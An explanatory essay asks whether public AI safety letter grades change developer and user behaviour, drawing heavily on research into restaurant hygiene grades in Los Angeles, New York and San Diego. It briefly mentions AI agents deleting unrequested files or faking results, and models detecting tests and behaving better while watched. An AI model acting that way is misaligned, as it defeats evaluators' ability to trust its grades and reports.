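# Whether public letter grades for AI safety change what developers and users do

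## How a public grade can change behavior

A public safety grade condenses many detailed measurements into a short published summary, such as a letter from A to F or a rating of one to five stars. Restaurants, hospitals, nursing homes, refrigerators and corporate bonds all carry such grades, and AI companies and models now receive them too. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, gave nine companies letters from C+ to F. Other organizations rate individual models. The question is whether these grades lead developers (the companies that train and release AI models) to build safer systems, and users to choose them.

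A grader has to decide what to measure, because "AI safety" can mean several things. It can mean how a company conducts itself, such as whether it assesses risks before a release and publishes and follows a safety policy. It can mean how well a model resists misuse, for instance by someone who wants help breaking into a computer network. It can also mean how an agent, an AI model that takes actions such as running code or sending email on a user's behalf, behaves at work, including whether it deletes files nobody asked it to delete or fakes a result it could not get. A careful company can still release a model that is easy to trick, and a model that refuses to help criminals can still be a reckless agent. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the company scores do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. A legislator may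 want the company grade, but an office manager about to give an agent access to the firm's mailboxes needs a grade for how that agent behaves.

### User choice and provider response

Grades work through user choice, when people move to better-graded providers, and through provider response, when the graded party changes what it does. The two are often connected. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" in which users receive new information and act on it, and providers notice the change in users' choices and improve. Every step has to happen for a letter grade to improve providers this way, which is difficult to achieve.

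Providers can also respond to public grades without any customers switching. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of health care reporting, gives two reasons: an organization may learn from the report where it is weak and fix the weakness, or its managers may fear for its public image. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes an experiment with Wisconsin hospitals that separates the two. Hospitals whose results were published made greater efforts to improve than hospitals whose managers received theirs privately, so concern about public image had an effect that information alone did not.

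Drinking water is a cleaner case still, because households can rarely change their water company. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on publishing quality information, report that large Massachusetts utilities cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent once the law made them mail contaminant reports to customers. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call this pattern the telltale heart effect. They say disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a considerable effect on those who must supply it, sometimes for the worse. A newer interview study, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), makes the same argument for mutual funds, where the duty to write an accurate document brings in lawyers and routines that shape the fund itself. That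 study relies on fund professionals describing their own work, so the water figures deserve more weight.

By contrast, published ratings often have little effect on what users choose. One study in Dranove and Jin's review estimated that health plan ratings led only 0.7 percent of retired US federal employees to choose a different plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each retiree who switched, or $1.11 averaged over all the retirees.

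Some of that weakness comes from inertia and some from how people encounter a grade. Fung and colleagues stress that people need information when and where they make a decision, in a form that suits it. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, but a hospital report card seldom does, since many stays are unplanned and insurance limits the options. Timing also matters in the stock market. When companies announce earnings late on a Friday, when investors are probably paying less attention, the immediate share price response is 15 percent smaller than on other weekdays.

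People also have to understand the grade. General Motors employees choosing a health plan responded to overall quality indices but not to the specific measures behind them, which is a good reason to publish a summary grade.

The grade must also measure something real. The issuer of TRUSTe, an online seal of trustworthiness, checked websites so little that those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Even honest measurement can be unreliable when samples are small. Most American public schools have fewer than 100 pupils in a grade level, and the margin of error around one school's average score is as wide as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all schools, so a letter grade based on that score depends partly on chance.

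Finally, the provider must be able to afford to improve. This matters for how providers respond to a grade but hardly at all for which provider users choose. India's Green Rating Project, which rated large pulp and paper plants, led to significant cuts in pollution at dirty plants but none at cleaner ones. Perhaps the owners of the dirty plants had more to be ashamed of, or perhaps their first cuts were cheap.

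### What happens at a cutoff

Publishing letter grades gives providers different incentives than publishing scores. Suppose a grader scores providers from 0 to 100 but publishes only letters, with cutoffs at 90 for an A, 80 for a B, 70 for a C and 60 for a D. Raising its score by one point costs a provider 1 unit of money, and each higher grade is worth 5 units through more business or a better reputation. A provider improves if the next grade is worth more than it costs to reach.

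The provider at 88 can spend 2 to gain 5, so it moves up. The one at 82 would have to spend 8 for the same gain, so it stays where it is. The one at 60 would have to spend 10 to reach a C. The provider at 97 gains nothing from its seven points above 90. If keeping them takes resources, such as staff time for an extra round of tests, it may let its score fall to 90. It will not let the score fall further, because it would lose 5 by dropping a grade.

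So scores move towards the cutoff from both sides, and an unusual number end up just above it. Economists call this bunching. In the example, it happens because the provider at 88 works harder and the provider at 97 eases off. Bunching can also happen when a lenient inspector gives an extra point to a restaurant that would have scored 89, so its cause cannot be determined from the scores alone.

Now suppose the grader splits each letter in two, with a cutoff every five points and each half-step worth 2.5. The provider at 88 still moves up, giving up 2 to gain 2.5. A provider at 84, which had no reason to improve under the old letters, now gives up 1 to reach 85. But a provider at 86, which would have given up 4 for an A worth 5, now stays put because reaching the A gains it only 2.5. The provider at 97 can drop only to 95 without losing its grade. If scores are evenly spread, as many providers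 improve as before, but they climb half as far on average.

Publishing the exact score is the extreme case. Each point is then worth half a unit and costs a whole one, so no provider tries to raise its score. But the provider at 97 now has a reason to stay there, because it loses value with every point it drops. Coarse letter grades produce more effort in this example only because a point is worth less than it costs. If each letter were worth 15 units, exact scores would give every provider a reason to improve all the way to 100, while under letter grades every provider would stop at 90.

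The value of a grade step depends on users, who may react more to the label than to the difference in the underlying scores. Dranove and Jin cite a finding that changes in hospitals' published rank affected patients' choices even after controlling for the underlying score. If users treated each half-step as a full one, the provider at 82 would move as well.

The theoretical paper *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) analyzes how a grader who cannot pay anyone should design ratings to motivate investment in quality. It shows that under a pass/fail test, every provider either fails or just meets the standard. Among designs without deliberate randomness, such a test is still one of the best when able providers outnumber weak ones. When weak providers are more common, it is better to set a minimum standard that everyone can reach and publish exact quality above it.

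### Why graders blur their own scores

Public grades can reveal quality that providers would otherwise leave undisclosed. Dranove and Jin describe an old economic argument that graders should be unnecessary because the best provider will disclose its quality to stand apart from the rest, then the next best will do the same, and so on until only the worst stays silent. In practice, disclosure stops earlier. Before the United States required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle, and the fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the law required them to list it.

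One reason the chain breaks is that applying for a grade takes time and trouble. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2018) models a grader that wants only to inform the public and providers that know their own quality and can choose whether to apply for certification. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a provider's reward is the quality the public believes it has, and applying reduces that reward by 0.4 for every provider. If the grader publishes exact scores, only providers above 0.8 apply. A provider at 0.7 would end up with 0.3 if it applied, but 0.4 if it stayed silent, because the public would assume it had the average quality of the silent group.

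With a pass mark of 0.5, the same provider does apply, because passing puts it in a group whose average quality is 0.75. The public learns less about the best providers but more about the middling ones, and the average squared error in its estimates falls from about 0.043 to 0.021. An "honors" scheme, which grants a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above that, reduces the error further, to 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative scheme when providers choose whether to take part.

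Actual environmental labels fit this pattern. In rich countries, 5 of 174 voluntary labels used exact or many-level grades, while all 5 mandatory labels did. The argument for coarse grades is that they draw in middling participants, so it applies only where a developer must cooperate, such as by opening an unreleased model to testers or answering a questionnaire. Anyone can test a public AI model or read a company's published policies, so the argument gives graders no reason to blur those scores. Because the model also treats quality as fixed, it cannot show whether grades lead anyone to work harder.

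In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) study how grading affects the effort of students who care mainly about their rank in class. Take a strong student who scores 90 with work and 80 without, and a weak one who scores 60 with work and 50 without. If the teacher posts exact marks, the strong student comes first either way, so neither has any reason to study. If the teacher instead gives letters, with an A starting at 85 and a B at 55, a strong student who doesn't study ties with a weak one who does. The strong student now has to study to be sure of staying ahead, and the weak one has a reason to study because the strong one might not. Dubey and Geanakoplos conclude that coarse categories often motivate such students best, that A's should be scarce, and that fixed cutoffs beat grading on a curve. The result depends on students caring about rank. AI companies may well care about it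 too, and the press encourages them to. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the companies' letters and which companies had moved up or down the table.

The best grading scale depends on how effort affects results. In the standard case that *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) analyzes, full disclosure draws the most effort. For innovative work, where more effort makes results more variable, the grader should group poor results together so that a bold failure carries little penalty. For maintenance, where more effort makes results steadier, the grader should group good results together and report poor ones in detail. Preventing rare accidents looks more like maintenance than innovation. If so, a safety scale should have one broad top grade and several distinct low grades.

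### Effort moves to what the grader measures

All of these models treat quality as a single number. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, drop that assumption. They study a worker with several tasks whose employer can reward only what it can measure. If the cost of effort depends on total attention, a larger reward for one task pulls attention away from the others, including any that can't be measured and so earn no reward. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and the model shows that a flat wage can be the best contract.

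For grades, this means that the case for a strong incentive on one measure weakens as the competing work becomes harder to measure. A developer might have ten safety engineers and a grade that depends on how often its model refuses a published list of dangerous requests. Assigning eight engineers to the list will raise the grade, but it leaves only two for other projects, such as studying how the model behaves when it runs unsupervised for a week. The harm is smaller if work on the list also makes the model safer in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which a large company could do but a small one might not manage.

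In this example the model does get better at refusing the listed requests. Gaming, by contrast, means raising the grade without improving what it is meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating. Researchers who searched Chicago's test results for suspicious answer patterns found severe cheating by staff in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year, and more of it after the city began holding schools accountable for low scores. Schools in several states also moved weak students into special education, where their scores did not count, although Dranove and Jin note a dispute over whether national trends explain part of that shift. AI developers also face a problem that schools do not, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better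 during the test. That would raise the grade even if nobody at the company intended it.

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in the quality they stand for. It can come from gaming or from lenient graders, like the smog inspectors who passed failing cars because a reputation for easy passes brought in business. Outsiders can't tell inflation from improvement by looking at the grades alone. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* argues that once gaming is possible, neither the government nor the public can tell from a met target whether all is well in England's health service. Distinguishing inflation from improvement requires a separate measure that the graded party has no reason to manipulate.

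Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence available in 2010 and found it divided. Buyers respond when a rating differs from what they already believed, and some sellers improve. But there is also considerable evidence from health care and education that sellers game the ratings at their customers' expense, and Dranove and Jin found "no consensus" on whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Most of the studies covered only the short run, before bad providers had time to leave the market or better ones to enter. One result is directly relevant to grades that carry no penalty. Across 42 American states between 1993 and 2002, laws that held schools accountable for results raised pupils' scores in reading and math, while publishing school report cards had no effect.

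## Restaurant grades in Los Angeles and the dispute over their effect

Supporters of simple public grades have often cited the hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County restaurant windows. In 2003 two economists reported that the cards had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent, and nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. A 2019 reanalysis traced the fall in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak. The evidence that diners and inspectors responded to the cards has held up better.

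### How the program began

County inspectors had been scoring restaurants out of 100 for years before the public saw a grade. They visited each restaurant at random times about twice a year and took off a set number of points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. They told staff what to fix but could not issue fines. They could close a restaurant only for a severe problem, such as an infestation, or after two consecutive scores below 60, and it could reopen once it had fixed the problems. A restaurant could therefore score in the 60s every year without penalty. State law required restaurants to show their latest inspection report to any customer who asked, but few customers seem to have asked.

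In November 1997 a local television station, CBS 2, showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens on three evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on January 16, 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card shows the number instead of a letter.

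Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to require restaurants to display their grade cards. In cities that had not yet required this, inspectors still issued a card, but the owner did not have to display it. By the end of 1998, about 80 percent of restaurants were in cities that required display.

### Scores and sales

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) examines whether the cards made restaurants cleaner. It uses records of every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, confidential sales-tax data on restaurants' quarterly revenue, and monthly hospital admissions across California. The program's hurried start helped the study because few restaurants could have anticipated it. It also helped that cities made display compulsory on different dates. Inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so for most of 1998 some restaurants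 had a card while others were still waiting for an inspection.

The average score in Jin and Leslie's sample of 13,544 restaurants rose from about 75 in the spring of 1997 to 90 at the end of 1998, but most of that rise came from changes in how the county scored restaurants. In July 1997 the county dropped the part of the score that reflected the inspector's overall impression, which added about 8 points. A revised list of violations in March 1998 added another 2.3. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the grade cards in cities that required restaurants to display them and 3.3 points in cities that did not.

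Even the 4.4 points are uncertain. Every restaurant inspected after January 16, 1998 received a card, so Jin and Leslie had no ungraded restaurants to compare them with over the same months. Scores had also dropped after the television report, presumably because inspectors became stricter, and part of the later rise may have come from inspectors becoming more lenient again.

The evidence on sales is stronger, because restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, an A raised revenue by 5.7 percent, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. A B raised it by only 0.7 percent, and a C lowered it by 1 percent. An A therefore brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B, a strong incentive by the standards of public ratings.

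Where owners could choose whether to display the card, an A raised revenue by 3.3 percent, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suspect that many diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet, which let restaurants hide poor grades. An AI grade that developers could choose not to show would have the same weakness.

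Diners may also have gained from lower prices. Jin and Leslie (2005), in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*, found that the price of eating out in Los Angeles and two neighboring counties fell by about 1.25 percent relative to other large urban areas. They suggest that the cards made people more willing to try unfamiliar restaurants, which increased competition. The price index covers three counties, only one of which introduced cards in 1998, so this is weaker evidence than the sales figures.

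Some restaurants kept clean kitchens even before anyone could see their scores. Jin and Leslie's *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* uses 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants to examine whether reputation was the reason. A chain has more to lose from a dirty kitchen than an independent restaurant does, because a customer who has a bad meal at one branch may avoid the others. Chains did score higher than independents before the grade cards were introduced.

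Jin and Leslie ran a sharper test by comparing franchised branches with company-owned ones. The owner of a single franchised branch bears only part of the damage a dirty kitchen does to the brand, so they have less reason to spend money on hygiene. Franchised Burger Kings scored 4.9 points below company-owned ones before the cards and 0.1 points below afterwards. Restaurants in areas with few repeat customers, such as tourist districts, also had worse hygiene.

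Reputation was a weak incentive overall, since only about a quarter of restaurants scored high enough for an A before 1998. The grade cards seem to have mattered most where reputation had been the weakest incentive. Before 1998, restaurants in poorer neighborhoods averaged 74.5 and those in richer ones 78.8, but in the first year of the cards both averaged just under 90. Similarly, an AI safety grade might matter more for an obscure developer than for a famous one, although users may also know very little about the safety of a famous company's models.

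### The fall in hospital admissions

Scores may have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Sales figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, because diners may respond to a grade card whether or not the kitchen has changed. Hospital records provided a measure that neither restaurants nor inspectors had reason to manipulate.

Los Angeles hospitals admitted 405 people for foodborne digestive illnesses in 1997 and 351 in 1998, a fall of 13.3 percent. Over the same year, foodborne admissions in the rest of California rose by 3.2 percent, and Los Angeles admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9 percent. Using both groups as comparisons, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards cut foodborne admissions by about 20 percent.

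Hospital admissions could have fallen without any restaurant becoming cleaner, if diners had moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones. To test this, Jin and Leslie ranked the restaurants in each area by score and split them into three groups, sized to match the shares that held an A, a B or a lower grade at the end of 1998. Ranking kept general score inflation from distorting the result. They used each group's revenue to estimate how many people ate there. If diners had only moved, admissions should have fallen by as much as the shift in revenue predicted. Admissions fell further, and Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

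The same estimates implied that meals at home had become safer by about as much as restaurant meals. Jin and Leslie attributed this to supermarkets also receiving grade cards.

They had one piece of evidence that did not involve hospitals. Violations related to the building itself, such as poor ventilation or walls in bad repair, fell by about 19 percent. An inspector cannot easily overlook such a defect, because the next inspector may ask how long it has been there. Staff also cannot fix it just for the visit, whereas they can wash their hands more often while an inspector watches.

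### The salmonella outbreak

The reanalysis began with a plan to test restaurant grading in a randomized trial in Seattle and the rest of King County. The researchers expected to look for a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions, but found that foodborne admissions vary so much by chance that a trial would struggle to detect a fall that size. They wondered why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

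In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records from the original five years to 1983 through 2009. They also collected records from 1990 to 2015 of the foodborne illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities. This second source includes many more cases. Between 1995 and 1999, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

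The longer series shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, a year before Jin and Leslie's data begin. The main cause appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Northern California had no overall increase in salmonella. Jin and Leslie had therefore compared Los Angeles, a county recovering from an outbreak, with the rest of the state, which included many places that had never had one.

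Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but did not introduce restaurant grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in the two counties.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the first year of the cards, the rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and 41 percent in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998. None had, but the method still produced an "effect" as large as the one in Los Angeles.

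The outbreak could also explain the finding that home cooking had become safer. That estimate did not compare Los Angeles with any other county, and safer eggs would have reduced illness from meals at home and in restaurants.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the statistical model. It used a single time trend for foodborne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles, although in the rest of Southern California foodborne admissions fell by roughly 17 percent after 1998 and other digestive admissions rose by about 9 percent. The single trend was a fall of about 5 percent for both. Admissions in Los Angeles changed almost exactly as they did in neighboring areas, but compared with that trend, Los Angeles seems to have had fewer foodborne admissions than expected and more of the others. Combining the two gaps gives an apparent effect of about 24 percent. With a separate trend for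 each kind of illness, the effect is close to zero.

When Ho and colleagues kept the statewide comparison and the original years, correcting the model reduced their estimate of the effect of compulsory cards from about 27 percent to 18 percent, which was still statistically significant. The effect became indistinguishable from zero when they compared Los Angeles with Southern California instead, or when they kept the statewide comparison but included campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning, which Jin and Leslie had left out.

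Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader concluded that there is little credible evidence that the cards reduced illness, but this doesn't show that the cards had no effect. Their estimate for compulsory cards, using Southern California as the comparison, is zero, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. In a working-paper version, they wrote that the better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. AI graders may face the same difficulty. If serious accidents are rare and come in clusters, counting them may not show for many years whether a grade has made anyone safer.

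Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply with the same title as the reanalysis, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They reported that the decline in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and Northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

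Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such a spillover is unlikely. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York City. Inspectors also needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, so the benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but the method shows an effect of the same size across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. If the cards did protect people in neighboring areas, that would also undermine the original study, which compared neighboring areas with one another.

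According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie accept that the corrected model's results are more trustworthy, and that Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California had similar hospital admissions for foodborne illness even after the grade cards were introduced. The two sides still dispute what caused the shared decline, but the outbreak explains it much better than the cards do. It explains why admissions began falling in 1994, four years before the cards, and why Northern California did not follow the same path. The trial in Seattle and King County, which ended up measuring reported illnesses, had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall, but it found no health benefit from grading.

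Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales. The sales finding, that diners favored restaurants with an A, is the most secure because it rests on tax records and randomly timed inspections. The case for cleaner kitchens is weaker than it was in 2003, because the illness result fails and so the comparison of diners' movements with hospital admissions fails too. The remaining evidence is the rise in scores, the drop in building violations and the disappearance of the gap between franchised and company-owned branches. All of it comes from inspectors' reports, so it is only as reliable as the inspectors.

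### Scores near the cutoffs

Before the cards, inspection scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, a dip at 89 and a smaller spike at 80. Restaurants could produce this pattern by doing just enough to earn an A, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were ignoring a violation to help restaurants that had missed an A by a point or two. Inspectors told Jin and Leslie that restaurants put much more pressure on them than before, and an unhappy manager might accuse an inspector of discrimination.

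Jin and Leslie called this mild grade inflation, provided that inspectors were helping only restaurants just short of a higher grade. Raising an 89 to a 90 adds one point, so it cannot explain an average gain of 4.4 points. Leniency across the whole range of scores could explain more of the gain, and Jin and Leslie could not rule out such leniency.

Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, found a way to tell whether good grades came from careful restaurants or lenient inspectors. Under the scoring rules in the study, most violations carried a fixed deduction of 1, 2 or 4 points, but for eleven others the inspector took off either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. Suppose a restaurant has lost 7 points when the inspector finds that the food is not cold enough. Taking off 2 more leaves 91 and an A, while taking off 4 leaves 89 and a B. A slightly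 cleaner restaurant that has lost only 5 points gets an A either way. If inspectors were judging only the food, the dirtier restaurant should be no more likely to get the smaller deduction.

For eleven violations, Los Angeles inspectors could choose between a larger and a smaller point deduction. In 140,163 inspections between October 2014 and September 2016, restaurants were 28 to 40 percent more likely to get the smaller deduction when their grade depended on the choice. Of the inspections that found at least one of these violations, 22 percent ended at exactly 90 points, the minimum for an A.

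Several details count against the possibility that restaurants produced this pattern by aiming precisely for an A. The smaller deduction was more common for all eleven violations, including poor hand washing, which takes almost no effort to avoid and is easy to hide from an inspector. It was also more common when the choice was between a B and a C, and few restaurants would aim for a B. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got an A this way did so only once in the two years, although a restaurant able to hit the cutoff on purpose should be able to do it again. On twelve occasions, four of the suspect scores came from the same zip code on the same day, which suggests that the same inspectors were involved.

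Makofske estimates that inspectors improved a grade in this way in as many as 5,921 inspections, which is 4.2 percent of the total but more than a quarter of those in which the choice could affect the grade. The true number could be higher, because this method would not detect violations that inspectors left out of the report altogether. Makofske calls the practice corruption, but the data contain only scores and violations, so they cannot be used to distinguish a bribe from sympathy for a restaurant that was one point short.

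Makofske blames the letters, because if the card showed the exact score, few diners would care that an inspector took off 2 points instead of 4 and turned an 89 into a 91. Some North Carolina counties print the score and the letter side by side in the same size type, although in 2005 Jin and Leslie knew of no study of how well that works.

Los Angeles kept its letter grades, but the county changed its scoring in 2017 in response to the bunching at 90, according to Makofske's *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment*. A restaurant with two 4-point violations now loses 3 more points, which leaves it with at most 89, too low for an A. The rule also gives inspectors' judgment more weight. Once they have recorded one 4-point violation, the restaurant loses 7 points if they treat the next as severe and 2 if they treat it as minor. That 5-point difference used to be 2 points.

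## Restaurant grades in New York and San Diego

Letter grades help diners only if restaurants get different letters and each letter is a fair guide to how clean the kitchen will be when they eat there. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten cities, counties and states, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had the same letter. In New York the letters varied, but a restaurant's result on one inspection hardly predicted its result on the next. Ho, a Stanford law professor, later led the reanalysis of Los Angeles.

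### San Diego's A's

San Diego County has graded restaurants since 1947. An A requires 90 points and a B requires 80, the same cutoffs as in Los Angeles. In November 2011, eight of the county's 8,941 graded restaurants held a B and none held a C. Among all the places the county scored, including some it did not grade, 703 had a latest score of exactly 90 and two had an 89.

Ho doubted that sixty years of grades had simply made San Diego's kitchens clean. A restaurant could pay $142 an hour for a new inspection, and of the 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90, half were back in the A range within about a week. These restaurants are too few to explain the cluster of scores at 90, so inspectors' judgment probably explains part of it. In 1980, one San Diego inspector told a newspaper that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that the inspector usually gave a warning instead.

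A restaurant's score at one inspection explained about a quarter of the variation in scores at the next. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80 percent chance of scoring at least 95 the next time, while one that scored lower had a 47 percent chance. The scores were a useful measure of hygiene, but the county lost nearly all of that information when it converted them to letters.

Because B grades were rare in San Diego, a diner who saw one knew that the restaurant was among the worst in the county. Ho accepts that San Diego's system is better than New York's at singling out the worst kitchens, but it is bad at helping people choose among the rest.

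As in San Diego, nearly all restaurants had an A in the data from North Carolina (99 percent), South Carolina (97 percent) and Louisville (94 percent). When Louisville lowered its cutoff for an A from 93 to 90 in 2011, the cluster of scores near the cutoff moved with it. Ho found little bunching in El Paso, Austin and Seattle, which scored restaurants without giving them letter grades, so the letters are the most likely cause.

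### How a New York restaurant gets its letter

New York City adopted letter grades for restaurants in July 2010. Its inspectors add points for violations, so lower scores are better. A score of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. Small differences in a violation's severity can change its points. Thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area add 6 points, while thirty-one add 7. Hot food kept too cool adds at least 7. A restaurant with both problems could therefore get an A with thirty droppings but a B with thirty-one.

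In New York, inspectors arrive unannounced, and a restaurant that scores 13 or less gets an A immediately. According to the NYC Health Department, a restaurant with a higher score gets no grade for that visit, and any earlier grade card stays in the window. An inspector returns unannounced, typically within a month, and the second score determines the grade. Every restaurant has two chances at an A, and diners cannot tell whether it got the A on the first or second inspection.

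A restaurant that gets a B or C on the second visit receives two cards, one with its letter and one that reads "grade pending". It can post either until a city tribunal has heard its case. Ho found that most chose "grade pending", which few diners would know how to interpret. Virtually none of the restaurants inspected in December 2011 was displaying a B or a C.

The tribunal can also lower the score. In the reductions Ho could identify, it cut scores by about 10 points on average, and in 117 cases it cut a score above 27 to zero. But the city reported that 83 percent of letter grades did not change on appeal.

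Fines give restaurants another reason to stay within the cutoff for an A. A restaurant that scores 13 or less pays no penalties from that inspection, according to the City of New York. When grading began, the fine for each violation could range from $200 to $2,000, so a restaurant that received a fourteenth point could lose its A and also owe a large fine. Before grading, 1,424 inspections ended at 13 points and 1,784 at 14. After grading began, 3,923 ended at 13 and 1,416 at 14.

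| Result | What diners see | Fines | Next round of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13 points on the first visit | A | Waived | 11 to 13 months later |
| 14 or more, then 0–13 on the second visit | A | Waived for the second visit only | 3 to 7 months later |
| 14 or more on both visits | B, C or "grade pending" | Due, unless the tribunal dismisses the violations | 3 to 7 months later |

Under this timetable, inspectors return sooner to dirtier kitchens, so poor letters come down sooner than good ones. Ho pointed out that A's would therefore accumulate even if inspectors handed out scores at random. Suppose any visit has a 40 percent chance of producing an A, and restaurants that miss an A on the first visit get a second. Then 64 percent of inspection rounds end in an A. If an A from a first visit stays up for twelve months and every other result for five, about 77 percent of restaurants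 will hold an A at any given time.

Those chances are close to the real ones. In the first year, 39 percent of restaurants got an A on the first visit, and 38 percent of those that scored in the B range got an A on the second. At the end of 2018, 22,136 restaurants had an A, or about 82 percent of those subject to inspection that year, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *Understanding NYC's Restaurant Grading System*, but that count is very weak evidence of conditions in the kitchens.

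### How well one inspection predicted the next

Ho compared first-visit scores from two successive inspection rounds for 14,552 New York restaurants. The earlier score explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the later one, compared with about 25 percent in San Diego. New York restaurants that scored in the A range on the first visit of one round had a 37 percent chance of doing so in the next, compared with 27 percent for those that had scored in the B range and 20 percent for those in the C range.

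The weak link may partly reflect real improvement, since a restaurant that does badly has a strong reason to clean up. But the link was just as weak among restaurants that scored in the A range both times. Mamoun's Falafel in Greenwich Village got 59 points on its first graded visit and 5 on the second, which earned it an A. In the next round it got 16 and then 9, for another A, and in the third round it got 27 and then 26.

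Differences between inspectors were one cause of New York's inconsistent scores. In a 2009 audit, the city comptroller found that some inspectors' scores averaged 15 and others' averaged 50, although the city was supposed to assign inspectors to restaurants at random. Ho also blames the scoring sheet. San Diego's sheet had one violation for rodents, insects and other animals, worth 2 or 4 points. New York's had separate violations for rats, mice, roaches and flies, and an inspector could give each one 5, 6, 7, 8 or 28 points. Other differences between the cities, such as faster restaurant turnover in New York, might also matter, but Los Angeles used a sheet like San Diego's and its scores were about as consistent as San Diego's. New York's scores were equally erratic before grading began in 2010, so grading did not cause the problem, but it did put the results in restaurant windows.

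The letters did carry some information, however. By the third year of the program, 79 percent of restaurants with an A earned another in the next round, while 54 percent of those with a B moved up to an A. Chain restaurants were also far more likely than independent ones to score in the A range. *Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior*, an evaluation by Wong, McKelvey and colleagues that the city's health department published in 2015, reports these figures.

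An organization that grades AI models could run Ho's check before publishing any grades. It would have two teams evaluate the same unchanged model separately, then count how often they gave the same letter.

### Did kitchens get cleaner?

Wong and colleagues make the best case for the program. They analyzed inspections of 43,448 restaurants from three years before grading to three years after, using the first visit of each round because restaurants have had the longest time to slip back by then. The share of restaurants that scored in the A range on their most recent first visit rose from 28 percent in July 2008 to 31 percent in July 2010 and 46 percent in July 2013. After adjusting for season, chain ownership and repeated visits to the same restaurant, they estimated that an A-range score was 35 percent more likely in the third year of grading than one to three years before grading began.

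The gain appeared only in the second year. Scores in the first year were slightly worse than before, which Wong and colleagues attribute to inspectors starting with the restaurants that had done badly under the old rules. They give the same explanation for why Ho, who had only 17 months of data after grading began, saw no general improvement.

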